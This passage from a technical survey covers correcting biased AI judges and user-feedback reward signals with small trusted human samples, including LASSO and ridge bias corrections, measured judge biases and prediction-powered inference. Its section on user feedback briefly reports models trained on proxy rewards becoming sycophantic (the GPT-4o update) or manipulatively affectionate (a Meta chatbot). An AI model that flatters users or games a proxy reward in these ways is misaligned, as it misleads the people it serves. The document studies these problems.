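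That is a good rate for such a small number of bookings, although the exact number is unclear. Bastani gives the booking rate as 0.005%, which would mean one booking for every two subsamples, but a footnote implies 0.6%. Only the second figure makes the experiment possible, because it gives about 60 bookings per subsample, of which about 20 would be left for fitting the correction after both rounds of holding out data.

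Clicks are more closely related to bookings than an AI judge's verdicts are to people's verdicts. A guest has to click on a hotel before booking it, so the probability of a booking is the probability of a click times the probability that the click leads to a booking. For rare outcomes, a logistic regression is close to a linear model of the logarithm of the probability, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. The bias δ is therefore roughly the effect of each feature on whether a click becomes a booking. Price quite plausibly dominates this step, because the guest has already looked at the hotel and found it interesting. People don't need an AI judge's verdict to reach their own, so there is no similar reason for the two to share most of their coefficients.

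The amounts of data also differ from those in the reward-model problem. Every impression had both labels, and clicks were only about ten times as frequent as bookings, whereas the developer in the running example has 2,000 times as many proxy labels as true ones.

### Diabetes at different hospitals

In the medical study, Bastani predicted whether a patient would receive a diabetes diagnosis at their latest visit. The true data came from 301 patients of a medium-sized provider, and the proxy data from 980 patients of two larger ones. The data had about 100 features, mostly indicators of past diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. The two-step estimator had the highest AUC by a clear margin, again over 100 random splits.

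Two diagnosis codes often appeared in the estimated bias. One, for impaired fasting glucose (a warning sign of diabetes), was on record for 4.6% of the proxy patients but only 0.6% of the target patients. The other, for overweight and obesity, was on record for 5.6% and 0.9%. Yet the two groups had similar rates of diabetes, 14% and 13%, and similar recorded body-mass indices. A physician told Bastani that doctors at the target provider may not want to make patients fast for the glucose test, and that the staff who enter diagnoses differ widely in which codes they use. So the codes mean different things at different hospitals, and a coefficient learned at one may be wrong at another.

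This explanation is convincing, but the two codes can't explain much of the improvement by themselves. Among 301 patients, 0.6% is two people and 0.9% is three, so correcting their coefficients directly changes the predictions for about five patients, only half of whom would be in a typical test set. The estimated bias also included differences in prescribing, which may have mattered more.

The study doesn't establish that the bias was sparse, either. After Bastani held out half the target patients for testing and 30% of the rest for tuning, about 105 remained, including about 14 with diabetes. A LASSO can find only a few large differences in so little data, whether or not there are many small ones. The choice of features could also hide differences. Of 184 initial features, Bastani kept those that a LASSO selected using patients from 376 other providers, which would tend to drop a feature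 that predicts diabetes at only one hospital.

### Varying the number of biased features

Later simulations varied the difference between the models more systematically, usually with several proxies at once. *Profiled Transfer Learning for High Dimensional Linear Model* (2024) first regresses the true labels on the scores of five proxy models, which gives each proxy a weight and corrects its scale. A LASSO then estimates the remaining difference. One simulation with 500 features varied sparsity more fairly than Bastani's. The remaining difference had either 8 or 60 nonzero entries, and their variance was 6 divided by their number, so their squares summed to 6 on average in both cases.

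With 150 to 300 true labels and 800 to 1,500 labels per proxy, the profiled method had the lowest error in both cases. Trans-Lasso, which selects and combines proxies before correcting them, came second, and a LASSO on the true labels alone came last. The corrections remained useful with 60 biased features, but that is only 12% of the 500 features. The true model in that case also had more than 300 non-zero coefficients, so a LASSO on 150 labels was easy to beat. The simulation also suited a method that starts by finding the weights, because it made the true coefficients a weighted sum of three of the five proxies' coefficients, one with a negative weight. In the case with 60 biased features, each proxy agreed with the true model on 200 coefficients but differed from it on 100 others, where only the right weighted sum matches the truth.

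Zhao, Zheng and Leng (2023), in *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning For High-dimensional Linear Regression*, increased the number of differing coefficients from 0 to 32 out of 200, in steps of four. Their method weights each proxy observation by how probable its label is under the true coefficients relative to the proxy's own, rather than accepting or rejecting a whole proxy dataset. They used 150 true observations and ten proxies with 600 observations each, and made either four or eight of the proxies relatively close to the truth. Trans-Lasso was slightly better than the basic version of the weighting method when the close proxies had few differences and fell behind as the number grew, but it always beat the LASSO on the true labels alone. Each differing coefficient was off by 0.5, so the bias became larger as it became denser, and the simulation cannot separate the two effects.

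The best evidence on a bias in every feature comes from researchers who favour ridge. Lyu and colleagues found that their ridge correction beat the two-step LASSO when 400 features were biased, but they gave every bias the same value, which makes this dense bias unusually simple. The true coefficients were random numbers between 0 and 1 before scaling, so they were also all positive, and the cosine of the angle between their vector and an all-equal vector is about 0.87. A bias of this kind mostly changes the overall scale of the proxy, so a developer could correct much of it with a single multiplier, or with one additional feature equal to the sum of the others.

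| Simulation | Features | Biased features | Sum of squared biases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani, sparse | 100 | About 10 | 0.1 | Two-step LASSO close to the oracle |
| Bastani, dense | 100 | 100 | 15 | Two-step LASSO slightly ahead of the weighted fit |
| *Profiled Transfer Learning for High Dimensional Linear Model* | 500 | 8 or 60 | 6 | Both LASSO corrections ahead of true labels alone |
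| Zhao and colleagues | 200 | 0 to 32 per close proxy | 0 to 8 | Trans-Lasso falls behind weighting as the number grows |
| Lyu and colleagues | 400 | 400 | 0.02 to 7.4 | Ridge correction ahead of the LASSO, worse than no proxy above about 1 |

Bastani's dense case biases every feature. The two later simulations of LASSO-based methods in the table bias at most 12% and 16% of the features, and the simulation of the ridge method has no sparse case. No simulation in the table compares the LASSO and ridge penalties while varying the share of biased features from a few percent to 100% and holding the size of the bias fixed. The worked example with 200 features makes this comparison by calculation, but only for uncorrelated features.

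Correlations can also differ between the proxy and the true data. *Simultaneous Estimation and Dataset Selection for Transfer Learning in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that this affects methods like Trans-Lasso, which pool several datasets before correcting the result. The pooled coefficients are roughly a weighted average, with covariance matrices as the weights. If these matrices differ, an error in one coefficient can affect others, so the pooled model can have a dense bias even if each proxy's own bias is sparse. A developer with a single AI judge avoids this problem by fitting the proxy model separately, as Bastani does.

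### Genes and spectra

On real datasets, more flexible methods can beat the LASSO correction, though the reason is not always clear. Zhao and colleagues predicted the activity of a gene called JAM2 in nine brain tissues from 1,089 other genes, using 12,386 observations from 31 other tissues as proxies. Compared with a LASSO on the target tissue alone, Trans-Lasso reduced the prediction error by 29.8% on average, and the two versions of their weighting method reduced it by 38.7% and 43.4%. The reductions they report for individual tissues average four or five percentage points higher for each method, but the methods rank in the same order. The benefit varied a lot between tissues, with Trans-Lasso's ranging from 8% in the frontal cortex to 66% in the cerebellum.

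The LASSO on the target tissue gave non-zero coefficients to 2–8% of the genes, Trans-Lasso to 10–14%, and the better of the two weighting methods to 38–81%. This suggests that many genes carry a little information about JAM2. It is weaker evidence that the bias is not sparse, because the difference between two dense models can still be sparse, and because a method that uses more observations can support more coefficients.

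The tablet spectra are a clearer case for ridge. Lyu and colleagues also ran that experiment with the two instruments' roles reversed and got nearly the same result, with typical errors of 4.8 for the ridge correction and 5.7 for the two-step LASSO. Pooling the two instruments' data with a ridge penalty gave errors of 5.1 in one direction and 5.5 in the other, both lower than the LASSO correction's. The proxy also made the results much more stable. Over 20 random splits, the standard deviation of the error was about 2.2 for ridge without the proxy and 0.2 to 0.3 for the ridge correction.

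### Features that people chose

The hotel and hospital studies use named features, which makes their results easy to check. Readers can see why price should matter more for a booking than for a click. When a correction involves the obesity code, a hospital can ask its staff how they use that code and, as Bastani suggests, replace it with the body-mass index. This change removes the source of the bias, so it can help even with patients who differ from those in the data.

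The names also help explain why the bias was sparse. Expedia records price in its own column because price is an obvious reason to choose one hotel over another, and the effects of obvious reasons are also likely to differ between two related outcomes. A random rotation of the 15 features would spread the price bias over all 15 coefficients, just as a network's representation can spread a bias about length. Nobody chose the coordinates of a network's representation to match people's reasons for preferring an answer, so the finding that one column out of 15 was biased can't be used to estimate s for a reward model.

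A table of named features can also make a bias look simpler than it is. The hotel data have no columns for the photographs or the wording of the description. If these affect clicks and bookings differently, the difference either goes unnoticed or shows up in the coefficients of correlated features, such as the star rating. A network's representation probably contains far more of what an AI judge and a person respond to. This gives a correction more information to use, but it also means the judge and the person can differ in many more small ways.

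## What has been measured about the bias of AI judges and user feedback

An AI judge that differs from people for a single reason may well have a sparse bias. If it rates answers as more thorough just because they are longer, it needs a correction on length, much as Expedia's clicks needed one on price. But a judge can have many faults at once, and a network's representation can spread each of them over thousands of coefficients. Researchers have measured many faults in AI judges and reward models, but few of these measurements give δ directly, and some of the best-known faults are not part of δ.

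### Faults of the judge that a reward model does not inherit

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, tested eight AI judges for four biases, with 500 items for each bias. They counted how often a judge switched from the right answer to a wrong one after a change that had nothing to do with correctness. Cutting the right answer to a maths problem down to its final number made judges switch in 31.3% of cases. The figure was 15.0% for giving the right answer a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones a cheerful tone, 12.9% for swapping the order of the answers, and 12.5% for adding a made-up claim that 90% of people preferred the wrong answer.

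Position bias adds the same constant to the log-odds of every pair in the Bradley–Terry regression, because the order of the answers is a property of the comparison and not of either answer. A developer can fit this constant as an intercept and then ignore it. If the developer shuffles the order and fits no intercept, position bias mostly makes the judge noisier, which shrinks all its coefficients by roughly the same factor. The bias persists in newer models. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, showed three judges 27,734 pairs with the answers in random order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%.

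As a judge, GPT-5.1 chose answers by models from OpenAI, its own developer, 12 percentage points more often than people did. A reward model's input doesn't include who wrote the answer, so this preference can enter δ only through features that OpenAI's answers tend to share. Refusal may be one of them. Wedgwood and colleagues found that a feature separating refusal from compliance with harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI answer and people didn't. A single named fault may therefore correspond to several coefficients, or may be a side effect of another fault.

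Tone and length are properties of the answer, so they belong in δ. But the length test by Yang and colleagues was extreme. The right answer had about two tokens and the wrong one 139, and the short answer also left out the reasoning. A judge that favors answers with reasoning would fail this test even if it had no length bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still chose the bare right answer 76% of the time, while the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 chose it only 20% of the time.

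### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides the cleanest evidence on individual features, covering length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate it, then rewrote those versions to remove it. Because both versions had been through the rewriting model, they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the study compared their majority verdict with the choices of four open reward models and three AI judges.

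A proxy's strong preference is a bias only if people don't share it. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also liked the lists, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of the pairs testing lists. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than half of the pairs. For sycophancy, the bias also depended on the type of proxy. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time and people about 50%, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

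Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 of the models' training pairs. In pairs where only one answer used lists, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Training apparently amplified the slight preference for jargon in the labels into a strong one. Some of a reward model's bias may therefore come from training rather than from its labels. The second step of Bastani's method can still correct such a bias because it works from the fitted model's errors.

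Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce the biases by training the models further on pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the original models had not overvalued those features. Estimating the bias from human labels guards against correcting for overvaluation that isn't there, since the estimate can be zero or have the opposite sign.

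These experiments can't show whether the whole bias is sparse. The researchers picked five features they already suspected, so we can't estimate the share of biased features among thousands of others from the share among these five.

### Fitting the gap on dozens of features

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, came closer to measuring δ. They assume that

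judge's score = β·(human score) + γ·X,

where X is a list of features of the answer, β is a single scale factor, and γ measures how much more the judge values each feature than people do. Its sign is the opposite of δ's. They recover the judge's score from the probabilities it gives to the possible verdicts, then fit β and γ to human verdicts on the same items. This is close to Bastani's second step, with the judge's own score in place of a fitted proxy model, a free scale factor, and no penalty.

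Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features, such as word count, bold text, sentiment and a language model's rating of creativity, and merged those that were strongly correlated. They fitted six judges to 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, and to about 2,780 human ratings of single answers from a benchmark called BigGen Bench. Because they tested many coefficients, they applied a strict correction for false positives. The table shows how many features were significant at the 10% level for each judge.

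| | Chatbot Arena | BigGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Features after merging | 37 | 31 |
| Significant with the correction | 3 | 3 to 8 |
| Significant without the correction | 7 to 11 | 14 to 17 |
| Expected without the correction if γ were zero | About 4 | About 3 |

After correction for multiple testing, the bias looks sparse, especially on Chatbot Arena, but it would look sparse even if many small biases were real. With one judge and 37 features, the corrected test detects a lone biased feature only if its estimate is at least about 3.4 standard errors from zero, a stricter threshold than LASSO usually applies. Without the correction, the judge and people differ on about half the features on BigGen Bench, about five times as many as chance would produce.

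The coefficient sizes suggest moderate soft sparsity. For GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena, the three significant coefficients are −0.54 for length, −0.32 for creativity and engagement, and +0.25 for bold text. They make up about 60% of the sum of squares over all 37 features but only 30% of the sum of absolute values. Noise inflates the small estimates, so the true shares of these three are probably higher. A LASSO that selected them would remove most of the squared bias in the 37 features but leave a long tail of small coefficients, a pattern that suits the lava method's two penalties.

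500 labels are too few to find most of these differences. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated the tests, without the correction, on random fractions of the data. A tenth of the Chatbot Arena sample is about 500 comparisons, as many as the developer in the running example has. Tests on that tenth found 8% of the differences that were significant in the full sample, and two thirds of the differences they flagged were not significant there. Tests on three quarters of the data still missed 31%. The number of biased features found therefore depends heavily on the number of human labels, and tests on the full sample presumably miss some too.

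One cause can also change a judge's bias toward several features. Telling GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers lowered its estimated coefficient for lists much more than its estimated coefficient for headers.

Most of the improvement in predicting human verdicts came from β and the cut-offs between verdicts, though the features in X also helped. This supports rescaling the judge's scores before looking for individual biases.

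### Even the sign of the length bias varies

All six judges valued length less than people did, on both datasets. This contradicts the usual description of AI judges and seems to contradict Bharadwaj and colleagues, who found that judges and reward models favour longer answers too much. Wedgwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 favours longer and more formal academic advice than Reddit users do.

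The studies measure different things. The longer answers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* add words but little content, whereas a long answer on Chatbot Arena usually contains more information, and the regression compares it with a short answer of equal creativity and similar formatting. The judges' instructions may also matter, since the three open judges on Chatbot Arena were prompted to value concise answers. But the three GPT judges had no such instruction and differed from people in the same direction.

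This is a problem for methods that remove a length bias without new human labels. Dubois and colleagues built a version of the AlpacaEval benchmark that subtracts the part of a judge's preference that length explains. If the judge already undervalues length, subtracting its remaining preference for length moves its ratings further from people's. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because Dubois and colleagues compared whole systems, while their own study compared single answers. Either way, a developer can't take the sign or size of the length correction from a published study and has to estimate both from their own human labels.

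### Gaps in features that nobody chose in advance

Hand-made features can reveal only the biases that somebody thought to measure. Wedgwood and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a representation as a list of features, most of them zero for any given input. They trained it on the difference between the two answers' representations in each pair. It produced 32 features, and a language model could describe 18 of them reliably. For each feature, they compared how much its presence raised an answer's chance of being preferred by people and by each judge, holding the difference in length between the two answers fixed.

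Several of the gaps between judges and people would have been hard to guess. All three judges preferred answers about concrete structures and measurable processes to answers that embraced uncertainty, while people preferred the opposite. The judges also disliked answers framed around personal growth and resilience, rather than emotions and empathy, by at least seven percentage points more than people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were about six points less favourable than people to answers that complied with harmful requests.

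The 32 features alone predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, while a neural network given the full representations of the prompt and answers reached 0.81 to 0.84. The features thus captured between a third and a half of the network's improvement over chance. The comparison misses any disagreement between judges and people that lies outside these features, including any that depends on the interaction between the prompt and the answer.

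The judges agreed with people on about 70% of pairs and with each other on about 82%. Part of that gap is human noise, but part is probably shared bias. On Chatbot Arena, too, length, creativity and bold text had significant effects with the same signs for all six judges studied by Maia Polo and colleagues. Combining several judges would not remove such biases, but a developer who switches to another judge may be able to reuse much of the old correction.

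### A sparse reward is not a sparse difference

Several studies find that a few features are enough to predict human preferences. These findings concern β_true, so they don't support the LASSO correction, which needs δ to be sparse.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, froze the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained a linear layer on its 2,048 features with a LASSO penalty. On two datasets of human preferences, the penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%, according to their summary. The layer used about 90 features when trained on 800 comparisons (4.5% of the features on one dataset and 4.2% on the other) and about 150 when trained on 3,200 (7.5% and 7.2%).

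That growth is one reason the percentages may not reflect the true number of relevant features. Yao and colleagues made the penalty proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many labels halved it and allowed weaker features to enter the model. The percentages would grow in this way if preferences depended strongly on a few features and weakly on many others. The baseline was also a layer without any penalty. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, a ridge penalty might have improved accuracy just as much. When they trained the whole network and penalised only its last layer, the gain was 0.9%.

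*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the internal representations of Gemma and Llama models. It kept 128 features that were active more often in preferred answers and 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. A small neural network then scored each answer from its projections onto these 256 feature directions. With about 1,000 labelled examples, this model was the most accurate of the reward models compared on truthfulness and beat most of them on two safety datasets, although the others fine-tuned a language model. This is good evidence that well-chosen features make 1,000 labels more useful. But each of the three tasks has a fairly narrow criterion, and 256 directions are still a lot for 500 labels.

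In a broader study, *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues examined seven preference datasets. For each, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on the differences between answers and used the features to predict people's choices. The average AUC was 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, with only about four active in any one pair.

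Here "sparse" describes the features of each pair, not δ. An autoencoder makes these features sparse, so two given answers differ in about four of the 32. All 32 coefficients can still be non-zero, because other pairs differ in other features. If a judge has a slightly wrong coefficient for every feature, δ is dense even though each pair reveals only about four of the errors.

Sparse coefficients in both models also don't show that δ is sparse, since δ can have up to twice as many non-zero entries as either. If the true and proxy rewards each use the same 150 of 2,048 features, their weights might differ on only five, which would be ideal for the LASSO, or differ slightly on all 150. Yao and colleagues' results are compatible with both possibilities.

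### Can better features make the difference sparse?

In the earlier calculations, a bias towards length was dense in a network's coordinates but sparse once length was a feature. Autoencoder features might also make biases sparse when a developer can't name them. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) studies when spurious hidden variables can be separated from those that reflect genuine quality. In its model, a text depends on both kinds of variable. The observed features mix the two, so one spurious variable can affect all of them.

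Their first theorem assumes that the developer can observe a stand-in for the spurious factor, such as length. If the spurious variables respond to it strongly enough, unlimited data determine the genuine part of the representation, up to a reversible recoding. The second theorem requires no stand-in, but it does require several labellers who each rely on a different small subset of the hidden variables. The data then determine the variables that all labellers share. These are the genuine variables only if every labeller uses all the genuine variables and no spurious variable influences every labeller.

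AI judges probably violate the last condition, because their biases are so similar. If they all underrate creative answers, the theorem gives no way to distinguish this fault from good taste. Adding human labellers would help, because a fault found only in the AI judges would no longer be shared by every rater. However, Ng and colleagues' proof assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how many human labels would be needed. A recovered variable may also be a recoded mixture, so the theorems don't guarantee that δ becomes sparse in the new coordinates.

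### Votes, thumbs and hearts

Most of the evidence about user feedback comes from what happened after a company trained on it. The thumbs-up signal was one of several changes in the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automatic evaluations looked good and users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. An A/B test of what users like shares much of the bias of a thumbs-up button, so it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

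Han and colleagues trained a chatbot at Meta on the proxy reward together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, users gave it 28% more hearts, so the proxy reward did predict what it was meant to predict. The affectionate goodbyes appeared when the chatbot was trained harder on the proxy reward.

Both failures can be described in a few words, "too agreeable" and "too eager to say goodbye", which suggests a bias along one or two directions. But neither company published coefficients, and people notice and name the most conspicuous fault, so there may have been many smaller ones.

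Movva and colleagues found that in votes on the public site Chatbot Arena, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19. Annotators of the HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, preferred answers that deflected unethical requests. For a developer who wants a safe assistant, the Arena votes are proxy labels with a large bias in one recognisable feature. Movva and colleagues relabelled the examples in which that feature favoured harmful answers, and safety on the RewardBench 2 benchmark improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance. This is the best example of a useful correction to a single feature of a language-model reward. But the researchers identified the feature from their own idea of safety, so they didn't have to find it with a few hundred labels.

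A proxy can also differ too much from the target for a modest correction to work. Wedgwood and colleagues report that on legal and academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Reddit users liked advice to take matters into one's own hands and automatic replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 preferred neither. The size of the bias depends on whose judgement counts as true, and a developer might reasonably decide that the Reddit votes are a worse guide to good legal advice than GPT-5.1.

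### The direct test

To find out whether δ is sparse, a researcher would need human and AI verdicts on the same large set of pairs. They could fit one reward model to each set of verdicts using the same features, put both on a common scale, and subtract the coefficients, as Bastani did with clicks and bookings. Both fits need the same pairs because different answers can change the coefficients even if the human and AI judges have the same preferences.

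Nobody appears to have published this test for the features that a language-model reward uses. Maia Polo and colleagues have human and AI verdicts on the same items, but only 31 or 37 features. They mention that a text embedding, a general-purpose list of numbers representing a text, could serve as X with enough data and regularisation, but they see no clear advantage in it. They may be right for predicting human ratings, but using an embedding would provide the missing test of sparsity. *DSArena* (2026), an evaluation of language models as data analysts, collects votes from people and three AI judges on the same 500 comparisons. It compares the human and AI votes on nine features, one at a time, so correlated features can each show the same gap.

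The data for a proper test already exist. Wedgwood and colleagues have human votes and three judges' verdicts on 27,734 pairs, along with an embedding of 1,536 numbers for each answer. If those features were uncorrelated and standardised, and most contests were close, each coefficient in the fit to human votes would have a standard error of about 2/√27,734, or 0.012, so a bias of 0.05 would be easy to detect. If the squared biases summed to 1 and all 1,536 features shared them equally, each bias would be about 0.026, or two standard errors. Many of these would be uncertain individually, but their combined effect would be clear, because noise in the human fit would add only about 0.22 to the sum of squares. Real embeddings are correlated, which makes the errors larger, but more data would reduce them. Chatbot Arena has released 100,000 comparisons with human votes, and an AI judge could label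 them all for under $1,000, at less than a cent per verdict.

In a second version of the test, the researcher would correct the AI-trained model with the LASSO and with ridge, using 500, 5,000 and 50,000 human votes, and compare the results on held-out votes. If the bias is sparse, the LASSO should do better, and the number of features it selects should level off as the votes increase. If that number keeps rising and ridge does as well or better, the bias is dense in those features. Repeating the comparison on autoencoder features would show whether changing coordinates helps.

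## Experiments that correct AI preference labels with a small trusted sample

A developer who doesn't know whether an AI judge's bias is sparse can still measure how wrong the judge is on average. Suppose the judge compares answers from two models, A and B, on a million prompts and picks A's answer 60% of the time. On a random 500 of these pairs that people also labelled, the judge picked A 305 times (61%) and people picked A 265 times (53%), so the judge overrates A by 8 percentage points. Residual correction subtracts this error from the judge's overall figure, which gives A a win rate of 60 − 8 = 52%.

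In general, the estimate is

(judge's average over n_proxy items) − (average of judge minus human over n_true items),

and its variance is

Var(judge)/n_proxy + Var(judge − human)/n_true.

Machine learning researchers usually call this prediction-powered inference. With a million verdicts, the first term of the variance is negligible, so precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary and how many items people have labelled.

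The only assumption is that the labelled items are a random sample of all the items. Their average error is then an unbiased estimate of the average error on the rest, and nobody has to list the features that cause the errors. This holds whether the errors come from one feature, thousands of features, or a rule that no linear model could express.

The method is general, but it corrects only the average it measures. The 8-point figure does not show which pairs the judge got wrong or why. If the judge overrates long answers but A and B write equally long ones, the average error can be zero while the length coefficient is badly wrong. The estimated win rate is then fine, but a reward model trained on the same verdicts would still teach a policy to write long answers.

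### How far to trust the judge

Plain residual correction can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. In the example, the judge and people disagreed on 150 of the 500 pairs. Only the judge picked A in 95 of them, and only people picked A in the other 55. The corrected win rate has a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.2 points for the win rate from human votes alone. When the two models are evenly matched and the judge favours neither, the correction helps only if the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 25% of pairs. The judges that Wedgwood and colleagues tested disagreed with people on about 30% of pairs.

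The remedy is to use only part of the correction. The judge picked A slightly more often in the labelled pairs (61%) than in all pairs (60%), which suggests that the labelled sample happens to favour A a little. Each of the usual methods adjusts the human figure for this difference:

estimate = 53% + k·(60% − 61%).

They differ only in the multiplier k.

| Method | k | Estimate | Standard error |
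|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes alone | 0 | 53.0% | 2.2 points |
| Tuned residual correction | 0.41 | 52.6% | 2.0 points |
| Plain residual correction | 1 | 52.0% | 2.4 points |
| Misclassification correction | 2.58 | 50.4% | 5.2 points |

The tuned version sets k to the difference between how often people picked A when the judge did (69%) and when it did not (28%), which is 0.41. Misclassification correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, works in the opposite direction, from how often the judge picked A when people did (79%) and when they did not (40%). It solves for the win rate that would produce the judge's overall 60% at these rates, which means dividing by their difference of 0.39. A worse judge makes this difference smaller, so the correction magnifies chance differences between the samples more.

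Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with many labels, this ordering holds for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. Plain residual correction has lower variance than misclassification correction, and the tuned version does at least as well as either. Misclassification correction is weaker because of its division step, not because it models error rates. A maximum-likelihood method that fits the win rate and both error rates jointly to all the data has the same large-sample variance as tuned residual correction. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups of outputs.

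Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair of models and two AI judges. They treated a random 10% of the votes as known, computed 90% confidence intervals for the win rate, and repeated this 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval based on the uncorrected judge never contained the true win rate. The corrected intervals nearly always contained it about 90% of the time or more, but they were wide, averaging 27 to 30 percentage points for the tuned method, 35 to 44 for the plain method and 76 to 96 for misclassification correction.

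These intervals are wide, and the study does not compare them with intervals from the human votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone give a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The experiment shows that correcting a judge is much better than using it uncorrected, but not that the judge added anything to the human votes.

### At most twice the labels

How much an AI judge helps depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited AI verdicts, tuned residual correction is as precise as having 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels. In the example, ρ is 0.40, so adding the million AI verdicts improves precision as much as having 19% more human labels, or about 590 votes instead of 500.

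Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no scores if it treats the items as a black box. They also show that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

To see why, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge is right about 90% of the answers. The judge is useful for identifying the 100 wrong answers. Even if it catches all of them, its 100 mistakes must all be correct answers that it rejects. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and the factor is 1.8. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the limit to four, but such a judge is hard to find for the newest models.

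A judge can agree with the truth often and still be worthless. If the judge in this example approved 90% of the answers at random, it would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have no average bias.

Dorner and colleagues found that savings in practice usually stayed below a factor of two, even where the theorem would allow more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the savings somewhat. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, GPT-4 as a judge came close to a factor of two but did not reach it, which fits the formula. For evenly matched models and a judge that favours neither, ρ is twice the agreement rate, minus one, so the 85% agreement reported for MT-Bench gives a factor of 1.96. Agreement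 of 70%, which is more typical of open-ended preferences, gives 1.19.

Their work also shows why each new model needs its own correction. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge would get right, and also some the judge would get wrong. A better model gives more correct answers that the judge marks wrong, so the judge ranks these models in exactly the reverse of their true order. The judge's average error on one model's answers may therefore not apply to another's.

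This limit does not apply to the LASSO or ridge, because both accept some bias in return for less noise. In the earlier example with 200 features, ridge used the proxy to triple the effective number of human labels, but only because the proxy's coefficients were close to the true ones. An unbiased method has to work however wrong the judge is.

### From an average to every coefficient

Training a reward model involves many averages at once. With uncorrelated, standardised features, each coefficient in a linear regression is the average of that feature times the label. Applying residual correction to each of these averages gives an estimate of the bias,

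δ̂_j = average over the trusted items of x_j·(human label − judge's label),

to add to the proxy coefficient. This is an unpenalised estimate of δ. It is right on average for every coefficient, whatever the shape of the bias, but each one carries the full noise of a small sample.

In the 200-feature example, the human labels had a noise variance of 4. If the judge's labels are equally noisy and the two errors are independent, the difference between the labels has a noise variance of 8. Correcting every coefficient for bias would then give a total squared error of 200 × 8/400 = 4, compared with 1 for the uncorrected proxy.

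The result changes if the judge and people share most of their noise. For example, both may rate an answer higher for a witty last line that none of the 200 features captures. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the noise variance of the difference falls to 1.6 and the total error to 0.8, which is slightly better than leaving the proxy alone. Bastani's second step cannot benefit from this shared noise, because it subtracts the fitted proxy model's prediction, which doesn't include the effect of the witty line on the judge's rating. A developer could also shrink the residual estimate of δ. By the earlier formula, the best ridge penalty would reduce the error to 0.44, compared with 0.67 for ridge on the proxy model's errors.

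### DB-DPO: correcting the loss

Xia and colleagues apply residual correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). The training loss is itself an average over pairs, so they can correct it for every policy that training might consider. Their method, DB-DPO (debiased DPO), minimises

(average loss on the AI-labelled pairs, with the judge's labels) − (average over the trusted pairs of w·[loss with the judge's label − loss with the trusted label]),

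where w is a weight for differences between the two sets of answers.

Let m be the policy's implied reward for the first answer minus that for the second. The loss is −log σ(m) if the label favours the first answer and −log σ(−m) if it favours the second, and the two differ by m. The correction is zero where the judge and the trusted label agree. Where the judge favours the first answer and the trusted label favours the second, the correction adds w·m to the loss, which pushes the policy towards the second answer.

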